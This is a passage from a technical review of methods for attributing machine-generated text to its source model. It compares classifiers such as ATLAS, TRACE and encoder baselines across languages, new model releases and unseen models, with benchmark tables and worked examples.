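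To adapt classifiers to the social sciences, Liu and colleagues added a small number of labelled texts from that discipline to the training data. They report an average gain of 3.7%, which they describe as a limited effect. But their two fine-tuned classifiers had lost only about 3 to 7 points on average when applied to the social sciences, so the gain may have made up a good part of the loss. The sciences and humanities would have been a better test of this method.

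### Other languages

Changing the language removes nearly all the vocabulary that English classifiers depend on. In *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts*, La Cava, Macko and colleagues (2025) studied news articles in 18 languages, written by humans or by one of seven models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Aya-101. With eight labels, chance is a macro-F1 of 0.125.

With training data in all 18 languages, the best classifier, a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, reached an overall macro-F1 of 0.93. It scored lowest on Chinese (0.85) and second lowest on English (0.91). A smaller encoder, XLM-R, scored lowest on English (0.65). La Cava and colleagues suggest that the generating models write more alike in English because they were trained most on it.

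They then trained classifiers on one language and tested them on the rest. The table gives the best score any classifier reached for each group of languages. The single-language classifiers and the one trained on all three languages had equal amounts of data, while training on all 18 languages used 18 times as much.

| Tested on | English only | Spanish only | Russian only | All three | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
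| Germanic (3) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Romance (3) | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Slavic, Latin script (5) | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Slavic, Cyrillic script (3) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Hungarian | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Greek | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.94 |
| Arabic | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.87 |

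All of these scores are above chance, so some of a model's habits carry over from one language to another. Most of them don't carry over well enough to identify the source of a single text, especially in Greek, Arabic or Chinese. English, the language of most attribution research, was the worst of the three training languages. Classifiers trained on Spanish or Russian did better even on the Germanic languages, which include English.

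La Cava and colleagues attribute Russian's advantage to its many word endings, which they think push a classifier towards deeper patterns than English word order does. They didn't test this directly, though classifiers trained on other Slavic languages transferred about as well. The overall average exaggerates the advantage, since eight of the 18 test languages are Slavic, but classifiers trained on Russian also did better than those trained on English on every other language group. Alternatively, the models' habits may be less distinct in English, so a classifier learns less about them from English texts.

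Classifiers trained on English often confused Llama 2 with Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of an earlier Llama. In other languages, they tended to label uncertain texts as OPT, while classifiers trained on Russian tended to label them as Eagle. Someone who used such a classifier to estimate how widely each model was used in those languages would greatly overestimate the use of OPT or Eagle. Correcting for error rates measured in the training language wouldn't fix this, because the bias appears only in the new languages.

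Changing the genre hurt the classifiers more than changing the language. La Cava and colleagues took the classifiers trained on news in all 18 languages and tested them on social media posts, mostly in those same languages. OTBDetector did best, with a macro-F1 of 0.24, down from 0.90 on news. Qwen3 fell from 0.93 to 0.19. Some of the loss comes from the posts being much shorter than news articles. Even so, classifiers trained only on Russian news did about twice as well on Greek, Arabic and Chinese news as these classifiers did on posts in languages they had been trained on.

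## New versions of known model families

Developers release new versions of their models every few months, so a classifier trained on texts by GPT-5 will soon have to label texts by GPT-5.4. The correct label is still "GPT", but the new release may write differently. Earlier attribution benchmarks did not measure this problem, and EvoBench, which has several releases per family, covers only binary detection. Ko and colleagues designed part of MAABench to measure it. For each family, they trained classifiers on the oldest of four releases and tested them on the other three.

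| Family | Training release | Test releases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
| Mistral | Small 2501 | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small 2603 |
| Llama | 3 (70B) | 3.1 (70B), 3.3 (70B), 4 Scout |

The later releases answered the same prompts used in the in-distribution test, with the same temperature and length limits, so only the release changed. A joint test also changed the domain and the kind of instruction, by having the later releases write the patents and Stack Exchange questions with the persona instructions.

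| Method | In-distribution | New domains | New releases | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 99.5% | 94.7% | 70.6% | 63.3% |
| OTBDetector | 99.5% | 94.9% | 70.2% | 63.5% |
| DA-MTL | 99.6% | 95.3% | 71.1% | 65.0% |
| Single linear layer | 99.6% | 95.0% | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Sniffer | 76.0% | 64.5% | 52.0% | 47.6% |
| StatEnsemble | 74.4% | 58.1% | 38.9% | 32.3% |
| ATLAS | 99.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% | 74.3% |
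| Chance | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The four encoder classifiers, at the top of the table, mislabelled about one text in 200 from the training releases and nearly three in ten from later ones. Their accuracy fell by 27 to 30 points on new releases, about six times as much as on new domains. When both the release and the domain were new, accuracy fell by about two points more than the sum of the separate drops.

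The table doesn't show which of the four designs is best. When Ko and colleagues retrained OTBDetector with different random seeds, its accuracy on the joint test ranged from 60.9% to 65.0%, which is wider than the gap between the designs. Methods other than encoders also lost accuracy on new releases. StatEnsemble and Sniffer, which both rely on how predictable a text is to other language models, lost 36 and 24 points respectively.

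### Accuracy by release and by amount of training data

The scores for new releases are averages over three releases. Ko and colleagues broke down the results of ATLAS and OTBDetector by release and found that both methods became less accurate as the releases got further from the one used in training. ATLAS did better than OTBDetector on every release except the newest GPT, where the two were within 1.5 points of each other. A classifier should therefore score above the average when it is one release out of date and below it when it is three releases out of date.

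More training data helps, but slowly. The figures below come from single training runs, so they differ slightly from the averages above.

| Training texts per family | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New releases: DA-MTL | 59.8% | 67.4% | 72.8% |
| New releases: single linear layer | 60.0% | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| New releases: ATLAS | 80.1% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| Both new: DA-MTL | 56.0% | 63.8% | 66.2% |
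| Both new: single linear layer | 56.7% | 60.2% | 65.7% |
| Both new: ATLAS | 67.2% | 72.1% | 74.3% |

Using 30 times as much data raised the two encoder classifiers' accuracy on new releases by 11 to 13 points. All the extra texts came from the old releases, so a classifier could learn more about GPT-5 from them but not what OpenAI would change in GPT-5.6. Training on 1,000 texts per family was enough for about 96% accuracy on the releases used in training, so a developer who can query a new release would probably gain more by adding 1,000 of its texts than by adding 29,000 from its predecessor.

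This remedy works only after the new release is available. Training on several genres seems to prepare a classifier for a new genre, and training on two or three old releases might similarly prepare it for the next one. MAABench doesn't test this because it trains on only one release per family.

### How ATLAS works

The encoder classifiers learn to predict the family from the text. ATLAS, Ko and colleagues' method, instead trains one language model for each family and attributes a text to the family whose model predicts it best.

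Training five separate language models would be expensive, so ATLAS adapts a single pretrained one, Qwen2.5-7B, and leaves its original weights fixed. Each family k gets two small additions. One is a learned vector, placed in front of the text, that acts as a label for the family. The other is a LoRA correction to the model's attention layers, which changes a weight matrix W into

Wₖ = W + BₖA

The families share the matrix A, but each has its own Bₖ. ATLAS trains 24.8 million parameters in total, or 0.33% of the model's size, with about 3.7 million specific to each family.

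ATLAS is trained with ordinary next-token prediction. If GPT wrote a training text, ATLAS switches on GPT's additions, then adjusts them and A to make each actual token more probable given the ones before it. The label only determines which additions are switched on, and the loss does not reward ATLAS for telling GPT from Claude.

To attribute a new text, ATLAS runs it through the model five times, once with each family's additions. Each run gives every token a log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token:

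ℓ(k, t) = log p(token t | earlier tokens, family k)

The obvious next step is to average these over the text and choose the family with the highest average. But a logarithm has no lower limit, so a single token that one family's model considers nearly impossible can outweigh many tokens that favour that family. ATLAS instead gives each family a score between 0 and 1 on each token:

r(k, t) = exp( −(1/T) × Σⱼ max(ℓ(j, t) − ℓ(k, t), 0) )

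The sum runs over the other families j. A family that gives the token a lower probability than family k does adds nothing to the sum, and a family that gives it a higher probability lowers k's score. When T is 1, the score is the product of the ratios p(k)/p(j), with every ratio above 1 clipped to 1. The family that gives the token the highest probability always scores 1, however large the difference.

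ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens, repeats this for T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and averages the four results. It then attributes the passage to the family with the highest final score.

### What clipping prevents

Suppose a new release of GPT writes "Overall it hums", and the only candidates are GPT and Claude. The first two words are typical of GPT, but the old GPT almost never used "hums". With T = 1 and made-up probabilities, the scores are:

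| Token | Probability under GPT | Probability under Claude | GPT's score | Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| it | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| hums | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average score | | | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Without clipping, Claude scores higher. The average log-likelihood is −2.91 for GPT and −2.30 for Claude, so the whole text is about six times more probable under Claude. That result depends entirely on "hums", which is 100 times more probable under Claude. With clipping, "hums" can lower GPT's score by at most one token's worth, and the other two tokens determine the result.

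Larger values of T weaken the clipping. At T = 8 alone, the averages are 0.85 for GPT and 0.89 for Claude, so Claude would win again. Because exp(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, a large T makes the comparison closer to one based on the plain sum of log-likelihoods. Averaged over all four values of T, GPT wins by 0.75 to 0.72. The final score therefore depends on both how many tokens favour each family and how strongly they do.

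Clipping should matter most when a new release writes differently from the one used in training. Each family's model was trained on plenty of text from the training release, so it rarely gives a word in similar text a very low probability. A new release can use words that its predecessor avoided, and the model may give any of them a very low probability, as with "hums". The component tests are consistent with this explanation. Ko and colleagues' variants of ATLAS were within 0.7 points of each other on the training releases and on new domains, but differed by up to 6.7 points on new releases.

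### Where ATLAS goes wrong

On new releases, ATLAS attributed 32.5% of Gemini texts and 13.7% of GPT texts to Claude. When the domain changed too, those figures rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. These two mistakes make up about 60% of its errors in both tests. It correctly labelled more than 92% of Claude's own texts and at least 76% of Mistral's and Llama's.

Because of this pattern, a "Claude" label is much less reliable than the overall accuracy suggests. Each family contributed the same number of test texts. For every 100 later texts by Claude, ATLAS also labeled at least 46 texts by other families "Claude", so the label was right at most 68% of the time, and at most 57% in the joint test. Someone using ATLAS to estimate market shares would put Claude's share of these texts at 27% or more, and at 33% or more in the joint test, when the true share is 20%.

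One possible reason is that newer Gemini models write more like Claude than like Gemini 2.5 Flash. Another is that Opus 4.6, the Claude release used for training, came out in 2026, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came out in 2025. If chatbots from the same period tend to write alike, text from any new model will look most like Opus 4.6, the most recent release in the training data. The later Claude releases also had less time to change from their training release, which would help explain why ATLAS recognised them so well. Training on releases of the same age would help to separate these explanations.

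ATLAS also does worse than its average when the domain and the release are both new. It loses 2 points on new domains, 15 on new releases, and 25 on the two combined. Its lead over the best encoder classifier shrinks from 12 points on new releases to 9 when the domain is new as well.

### Does modelling the text avoid shortcuts?

Ko and colleagues attribute ATLAS's advantage to learning to predict the whole text. They argue that this prevents it from relying only on cues that happen to work on the training data, as a classifier that predicts the label directly can. They take this idea from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025).

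Suppose GPT ended nearly all its training texts with the same phrase. An encoder classifier could learn the phrase and soon give "GPT" a probability of 0.999 on those texts. The slope of the loss for those texts is then only −0.001, so further training on them barely changes the classifier. ATLAS's model of GPT also learns the phrase, but it is trained to predict every other token too, so it keeps learning other patterns in GPT's writing. ATLAS can still use those patterns if a new release drops the phrase.

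Li and colleagues tested this on four image datasets and one collection of online comments, so the earlier evidence for text comes from a single dataset. On the hardest group of comments, the approach reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 53.3% for a standard classifier and 58.1% for the best of the other remedies they tried. But accuracy on ordinary test comments fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. ATLAS shows no such drop, possibly because it starts from a pretrained language model, while Li and colleagues trained their model from scratch.

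The component tests help show how much of ATLAS's advantage comes from modelling the text. All scores below are for 10,000 training texts per family.

| Method | New releases | Both new |
|---|---|---|
| Best encoder classifier | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| ATLAS with only the prefix vector specific to each family, no clipping | 76.1% | 66.1% |
| ATLAS with separate corrections, no clipping | 78.2% | 67.0% |
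| Full ATLAS | 82.8% | 72.1% |

About two thirds of ATLAS's 14-point lead on new releases comes from modelling the text, and the rest comes from clipping. This supports the explanation that modelling the text teaches ATLAS more cues. On the joint test, where shortcuts should do the most damage, ATLAS without clipping scores only 3 points higher than the best encoder classifier. Those scores come from single runs, and changing the random seed can shift an encoder classifier's score by more than 3 points. Clipping adds another 5 points, more than half of the total lead, by stopping a few tokens from deciding the answer rather than by learning more cues.

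The results on OpenTuringBench support the explanation more strongly. The benchmark's single genre and prompt make shortcuts easy to learn, and ATLAS leads by much more there, as the explanation predicts. It attributed 95.7% of the essays correctly, against 62.2% for the best encoder classifier. It was also more accurate than the encoder classifiers on articles written at higher temperatures (89.7%) and on articles rewritten by models (98.8%). But the individual components were tested only on MAABench, so it isn't clear how much of the 33-point lead on essays comes from clipping.

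The size of the underlying model doesn't explain ATLAS's advantage on new releases. With a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, ATLAS was 78.3% accurate, better than any of the encoder classifiers built on a 7-billion-parameter model. But this small version was no better than those classifiers on the joint test, and it was clearly worse on new domains, at 88.2%. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with OLMo-2-7B, from a different developer, changed ATLAS's accuracy by less than a percentage point on every test.

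Ko and colleagues re-implemented all four rival methods on the same LLM2Vec encoder, with nearly the same training settings as ATLAS. This is fairer than using the original versions of DeTeCtive, OTBDetector and DA-MTL, which had much smaller encoders. But it also weakens the comparison, because the four similar scores are not independent findings. All four could be lower because the shared encoder or settings work badly on new releases. Ko and colleagues tried other underlying models for ATLAS but not for its rivals.

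Shortcuts can't be the whole problem, because ATLAS itself lost 15 points on new releases. Some of that loss may be unavoidable if new Gemini texts and old Claude texts are alike, but results from prompted chatbots suggest that much of it is avoidable. In the test by Desai and colleagues, which used texts from models released between September 2024 and October 2026, the best chatbots named the right lab for 98% of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts. Some recognisable traits therefore seem to last through two years of releases. However, the chatbots' training data may have included writing by many of these models, an advantage that MAABench rules out.

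Researchers could test the explanation more directly by adding a known shortcut, such as a closing phrase that only GPT uses, to the training texts and removing it from the test texts. If Ko and colleagues are right, ATLAS should lose much less accuracy than the encoder classifiers.

### Comparing likelihoods without training

ATLAS needs new training whenever its developer adds a model family. In *kNNProxy*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2026) instead estimate each model's likelihoods by looking up examples. They designed the method mainly for binary detection but also tried it on attribution.

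For each candidate model, they go through a collection of its texts and store every context together with the token that came next. The context is stored as a vector computed by a fixed language model. To score a new text, the method takes each position in turn, finds the k stored contexts most similar to the current one, and checks which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. It then blends this with the fixed model's own prediction:

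p = λ × p(fixed model) + (1 − λ) × p(stored examples)

Suppose the fixed model gives the next token a probability of 0.02, but in the stored texts by GPT, that token followed 40% of the similar contexts by weight. With λ at 0.5, the blended probability for GPT is 0.21. If the token followed only 2% of the similar contexts in Claude's texts, the blended probability for Claude is 0.02, so the token counts in favour of GPT. The method attributes the passage to the model with the highest total log-likelihood.

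On texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2 70B, the method was 84% accurate on average, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy was highest for Llama 2 (94%) and PaLM 2 (88%), and the most common mistake was to confuse Claude with one of those two. Some of the texts had been paraphrased or otherwise altered to evade detection, which made the task harder. But this was an in-distribution test, because the stored examples came from the same four models and benchmark as the test texts. Fine-tuned encoders usually score well above 84% in such tests.

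The method is appealing for new releases because it can be updated without training, just by collecting and storing their texts. Wong and colleagues didn't test how well examples from an old release work on its successor. For detection, they preferred to organise stored examples by topic, partly because topics change less than the list of commercial models does.

Their work also provides separate evidence for clipping. Replacing every token log-likelihood below −7.5 with −7.5 raised their detector's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.943. A stricter limit of −5 brought it back to 0.916, presumably because it also removed useful evidence. Their limit applies to each model separately, whereas ATLAS clips the difference between models. In the example above, the log-likelihood of "hums" under GPT is −6.9, so a limit of −7.5 would leave it unchanged and the text would still be attributed to Claude.

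### Why larger models of the same family cause little trouble

Classifiers transfer much better to a different size of a familiar model than to a new release. In OpenTuringBench, La Cava and Tagarelli trained classifiers on texts by models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, then tested them on news articles by versions of those two models with about 70 billion parameters. Ko and colleagues repeated the test with their own methods.

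| Method | Original sizes | Larger Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| OTBDetector | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| DA-MTL | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Single linear layer | 89.9% | 86.6% |
| ATLAS | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Three of the four encoder classifiers lost less than one point of accuracy. The averages probably understate the effect, because only two of the seven models in the test changed size. If accuracy on the other five stayed the same, the loss on the two larger models was three and a half times the average, which is only about 1 to 2 points for those three classifiers but nearly 12 for the single linear layer.

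La Cava and Tagarelli's original results agree, except for DeTeCtive, whose F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.742. Their own OTBDetector had an F1 of 0.995. DeTeCtive's drop looks like a scoring problem, because its reported recall of 0.742 and precision of 0.990 are incompatible if every text received one of the eight labels. With about 26% of the texts mislabelled and all the labels equally common, the average precision could be at most about 0.92.

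These results are consistent with the finding that sizes of one model are hard to tell apart, because both follow from similarities in how related models write. If Llama 3.1 70B writes much like Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier asked which of the two wrote a text will often be wrong, and a classifier trained on the smaller one will recognise the larger one as Llama.

The total variation distance between two versions of a model limits how much accuracy a family classifier can lose on the new one. The classifier labels some set of texts "Llama", and the probability of that set can't differ between the two versions by more than this distance. So if the classifier recognises 99% of the old model's texts and the distance is 0.2, it must recognise at least 79% of the new model's. The actual loss can be much smaller, because a difference between versions lowers accuracy only if it makes the new model's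 texts look like another family's. For example, if the 70-billion-parameter Llama writes longer sentences than the small one but both open their news stories in a way that no other family does, a classifier can still recognise the family from the openings, even though sentence length distinguishes the two sizes.

The same reasoning works in reverse for Gemini. ATLAS recognised more than 97% of Gemini 2.5 Flash texts but at most 67.5% of those by later releases, on nearly identical prompts. The distance between the old and new Gemini texts must therefore be at least 0.29, so an ideal classifier could tell them apart at least 64% of the time.

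A new release usually involves new training data and methods, while sizes released together tend to share them, so one would expect releases to differ more than sizes do. Two-way tests by Modarres and colleagues only partly bear this out:

| Pair | Accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% |
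| Qwen 8B and Qwen 14B | 61.1% |
| Qwen 8B and Qwen 32B | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 72.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 82.5% |

Later Llama releases were progressively easier to tell from Llama 3.1 70B, and both differed from it more than the 8-billion-parameter version did. But two sizes of Qwen were as easy to tell apart as two generations of Llama, so a change of size can also hurt a classifier's transfer. The easiest pair in the table to tell apart was Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, which differ in both product line and release. MAABench uses only Opus models for Claude, so its results may not apply to a classifier trained on Opus and used on texts by Haiku.

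## Models absent from training

A classifier that is 97% accurate on the five models it was trained on will be only 68% accurate overall if 30% of the texts it receives come from a sixth model. It mislabels every text from the sixth model because it has no label for that model, and it correctly labels 97% of the remaining 70%, or 67.9% of all texts. Even perfect accuracy on the five models would raise overall accuracy only to 70%.

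A particular label can be much less reliable than that. In a set of 1,000 texts, 140 might come from each of the five known models and 300 from the sixth. If the classifier spreads the sixth model's texts evenly over its five labels, each label is right about 68% of the time. But if the sixth model writes like Claude and the classifier labels all 300 of its texts "Claude", about 440 texts get that label, and Claude wrote only 31% of them.

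A classifier can still correctly label text from a new release of a known model family, but it has no correct label for text from a developer missing from its training data. In that case, the only right answer is to decline to name a model.

### What a confidence threshold costs

Suppose a confidence threshold rejects 80% of the sixth model's texts and 10% of the known models' texts. These made-up numbers show what happens to the 1,000 texts:

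| | No threshold | With threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Known models, right name | 679 | 620 |
| Known models, wrong name | 21 | 10 |
| Known models, rejected | 0 | 70 |
| Sixth model, wrong name | 300 | 60 |
| Sixth model, rejected | 0 | 240 |

With the threshold, the share of correct answers rises from 68% to 86%, and when the classifier names a model, it is right 90% of the time. However, it fails to attribute 59 texts that it would have labelled correctly without the threshold. If every text came from a known model, the threshold would lower accuracy from 97% to 89%. If all errors count equally, the threshold is worth using only when unseen models write more than about a tenth of the texts. An investigator who considers a false accusation worse than a missed one would want the threshold even if unseen models were rarer than that.

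A developer can use extra texts from the known models to measure in advance how many correct attributions the threshold will reject. It is harder to estimate how many texts from unseen models will pass the threshold, because the developer has none to test. One solution is to hold out a known model, train the classifier on the others, and test it on the held-out model's texts. The less the held-out model resembles the models that appear later, the less reliable this estimate is.

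Rejection could in principle fail completely, because softmax confidence can be higher on an unfamiliar text than on a familiar one, as in the earlier DeepSeek example. In practice, confidence usually helps somewhat to tell the two apart. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) trained a network to recognise 17 image generators, then tested it on images from those and ten others. Rejecting images on which the top label won by a small margin gave a score of 0.875 out of a maximum of 1. This score measures, over all thresholds, how many images from known generators the network attributes correctly for a given rate of false attributions on images from unseen ones.

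### Holding out one model at a time

GhostWriteBench, Shetty and colleagues' benchmark of machine-written books, is one of the few direct tests of this problem for text. It has 325 books by ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each book, the model wrote an outline and then the text segment by segment, with the outline, the previous segment and a running summary in its prompt. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book, where titles and author names could reveal the source.

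In each of three random splits, five models had at least ten training books and the other five had three to five. The researchers chose each method's threshold on a small set of extra books from known models and kept it the same for every test, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance whether a text came from a known model. The table gives macro-F1 for the models with ample data, with the standard deviation over the three splits. In the last column, the classifier had trained on none of the tested model's books, so the only right answer was to reject them.

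| Method | Known genres | New genres | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram counts | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.35 |
| BERT-AA | 0.96 ± 0.04 | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.05 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.49 ± 0.22 |
| TRACE, ranks | 0.78 ± 0.06 | 0.66 ± 0.12 | 0.20 ± 0.08 |
| TRACE, entropy (overlap) | 0.91 ± 0.06 | 0.82 ± 0.08 | 0.58 ± 0.20 |
| TRACE, entropy (slope) | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.10 | 0.37 ± 0.03 |

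BERT-AA is a fine-tuned BERT that splits a book into 512-token chunks, classifies each chunk and averages the predictions. Its F1 fell by 0.06 on new genres but by 0.67 on unseen models. The score of DeTeCtive, a contrastive method, also fell far more on unseen models than on new genres.

Scores vary too much between splits to rank the methods on unseen models. N-gram counting scored 0.28 with a standard deviation of 0.35, so its result depended heavily on the split. The gap between DeTeCtive and the best version of TRACE is 0.09, less than half of either method's standard deviation. With about 30 books per model, a few books can change a score noticeably.

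The last column also depends heavily on the threshold. A method that rejected every book would score 1.0 there and 0 in the other two columns. Shetty and colleagues therefore measured AUROC, which needs no threshold, on equal numbers of books by known and unseen models. Here, AUROC is the probability that a method assigns higher confidence to a known model's book than to an unseen model's.

| Method | AUROC |
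|---|---|
| TRACE, entropy (either version) | 0.92 |
| N-gram counts | 0.90 |
| BERT-AA | 0.83 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.81 |
| TRACE, ranks | 0.72 |

By this measure, n-gram counting is almost as good as TRACE, and BERT-AA is slightly better than DeTeCtive. So the classifiers are usually less confident about books by unseen models. Much of the failure in the previous table comes from thresholds that were too low to use this difference in confidence. BERT-AA's threshold was 0.5 in all three splits, and n-gram counting's was 0.40 in two of them and 0.75 in the third.

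### How TRACE works

TRACE doesn't learn from labels. It passes a book through a small language model, GPT-2, and records one number for each token. In the rank version, this is the position of the actual token in GPT-2's list of predictions, so a rank of 1 means that GPT-2 considered it the most likely. In the entropy version, it is GPT-2's uncertainty about the next token,

e = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

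where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when GPT-2 is certain and 0.69 when it considers two tokens equally likely and rules out the rest.

TRACE then uses pairs of consecutive numbers. Suppose one text has the ranks 1, 50, 1, 50 and another has 1, 1, 50, 50. Both have an average rank of 25.5, but the first text alternates between predictable and surprising words, while the second groups them. The pairs capture this difference because they are (1, 50), (50, 1), (1, 50) for the first text and (1, 1), (1, 50), (50, 50) for the second. Even on known models and genres, a classifier that used only a book's average rank had an F1 score of 0.27, and one that used only its average entropy had a score of 0.33.

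A book's fingerprint is a 50-by-50 grid built from its pairs. For ranks, TRACE groups similar ranks together and counts the pairs that fall in each cell. For entropy, the grid is a smoothed map of the density of pairs. TRACE stores a fingerprint for every training book and attributes a new book to the model with the closest stored fingerprint, unless that fingerprint is too far away.

The two entropy versions differ only in how they measure closeness. One uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical grids and 1 for grids with no filled cells in common. The other treats each grid as a surface and averages the angle between the two surfaces at each point. On unseen models, the Jensen–Shannon version scored 0.58 and the angle version 0.37. The order reversed when Shetty and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with Google's Gemma, with the Jensen–Shannon version scoring 0.54 and the angle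 version 0.69.

TRACE has a clearer advantage when training books are scarce. For models with three to five training books, its slope version scored 0.67 on known genres and 0.49 on new ones, compared with 0.53 and 0.27 for DeTeCtive. None of the methods had trained on human writing, but both entropy versions of TRACE scored 1.00 at rejecting books by ten human authors, while DeTeCtive scored 0.16. Those books came from Project Gutenberg, which holds mostly older works, so the test doesn't show that TRACE would reject a modern novel as reliably.

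TRACE needs long texts. Accuracy stopped improving at about 10,000 tokens per book for the entropy version and about 50,000 for the rank version. Shetty and colleagues call adapting it to texts of under 10,000 tokens an open problem, so it is not yet useful for a product review or an email.

### The same trade-off in six languages

*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 928 books by five models in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. With ample training data, n-gram counting was the best method on unseen models in every language except Russian, where it was a close second. Its average F1 was 0.94, compared with 0.67 for DeTeCtive, 0.55 for either entropy version of TRACE and 0.46 for XLM-R, the fine-tuned encoder.

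N-gram counting had scored only 0.28 in GhostWriteBench. Having fewer models to tell apart may have helped, but the thresholds were also much higher this time. The researchers published results with and without them, which makes it possible to see what they cost:

| Language | Threshold | Known genres: without → with | New genres: without → with | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.66 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 0.73 |
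| English | 0.76 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chinese | 0.87 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.94 | 1.00 → 0.80 | 1.00 → 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Italian | 0.95 | 1.00 → 0.90 | 0.97 → 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 1.00 → 0.87 | 0.97 → 0.63 | 0.99 |

In German, Italian and Spanish, the classifier rejected almost every book by an unseen model, but it also rejected many books that it would have attributed correctly. These mistaken rejections were most common on new genres, because unfamiliar genres and unfamiliar models both lower the classifier's confidence, and a threshold can't separate the two causes. The English result shows that a good threshold can avoid nearly all of the mistaken rejections, though this may be partly luck, since there were only 61 English test books.

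More training data sometimes made XLM-R worse at rejecting texts from unseen models. When it was trained on more books, its F1 on unseen models fell in English, Italian and Chinese. In English it fell from 0.49 to 0.33, even though F1 on known models and genres rose from 0.70 to 1.00. Greco and colleagues suggest that XLM-R becomes overconfident. That would fit with cross-entropy training, because the loss keeps shrinking as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, and nothing penalises high confidence on texts from other models. DeTeCtive improved with more data in all six languages.

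TRACE's results varied too much to support a general claim about it. The overlap version scored 0.96 on unseen models in Spanish and 0.05 in Italian.

### Unseen models with known relatives

An unseen model is harder to reject when the classifier was trained on a related model. Six of the ten models in GhostWriteBench come in pairs (two GPTs, two Geminis and two Qwens), so holding one out leaves the other in the training data. Averaged over seven methods, the F1 for rejecting these six was 0.29, compared with 0.45 for the four unpaired models. Scores for individual models ranged from 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.53 for DeepSeek.

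Shetty and colleagues also found that the trained classifiers tended to confuse models of the same family. To measure this for unseen models, they rescored the results so that naming another model from the same family counted as correct and rejection didn't. Among the models with few training books, BERT-AA's score rose from 0.04 to 0.55. Among those with ample data, its score fell from 0.29 to 0.09, and DeTeCtive's fell from 0.49 to 0.15.

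The amount of training data may explain this difference. In two of the three splits, whenever one member of a pair had few books, the other had many. When the member with few books was held out, the classifier had learned to recognise its relative well and would tend to assign the held-out model's texts to that relative, but it had barely learned to recognise the relative when the member with many books was held out.

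The experiment on image generators found the same weakness. Its network was worst at rejecting fine-tuned variants of known generators, which it attributed with high confidence to a known generator from the same family. That attribution is still correct for an investigator who only needs to know which company to contact.

### Adding a new model from a few examples

Once a developer knows of a new model and has some of its texts, they can add it to the classifier's list. *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text using Style Representations* (Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method that needed only a handful of texts. Its encoder learned style entirely from human writing, using Reddit comments by five million users. A contrastive loss trained it to give similar embeddings to comments that the same person wrote at different times. Because people discuss different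 subjects over the months, this rewards the encoder for attending to style. To add a language model, a developer embeds a few of its texts and compares new texts with them by cosine similarity.

The best version of the encoder scored 0.97 at separating a model's writing from human writing, given ten short passages from that model as a sample and ten more to classify. The score is an AUROC limited to thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, rescaled so that chance is 0.5. The models were from 2023 or earlier, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the texts were in genres that the encoder hadn't trained on. An ordinary encoder trained on meaning scored 0.72.

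The reported tests only compare machine text with human text, so these scores don't measure how often the method names the right model. Rivera Soto and colleagues say the method can name the right model, and in their plots the models form separate groups. Telling a new model's text from that of an older, related model is likely to be harder than telling it from a Reddit user's.

Liu and colleagues tested few-shot attribution on academic texts, using embeddings from a classifier already trained on human writing and text from four models. The most stable method averaged the embeddings of each source's examples and assigned each new text to the source with the nearest average. Going from 1 to 20 examples per source helped only a little, and results dropped quickly when they added two new models instead of one.

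### Why classifiers forget

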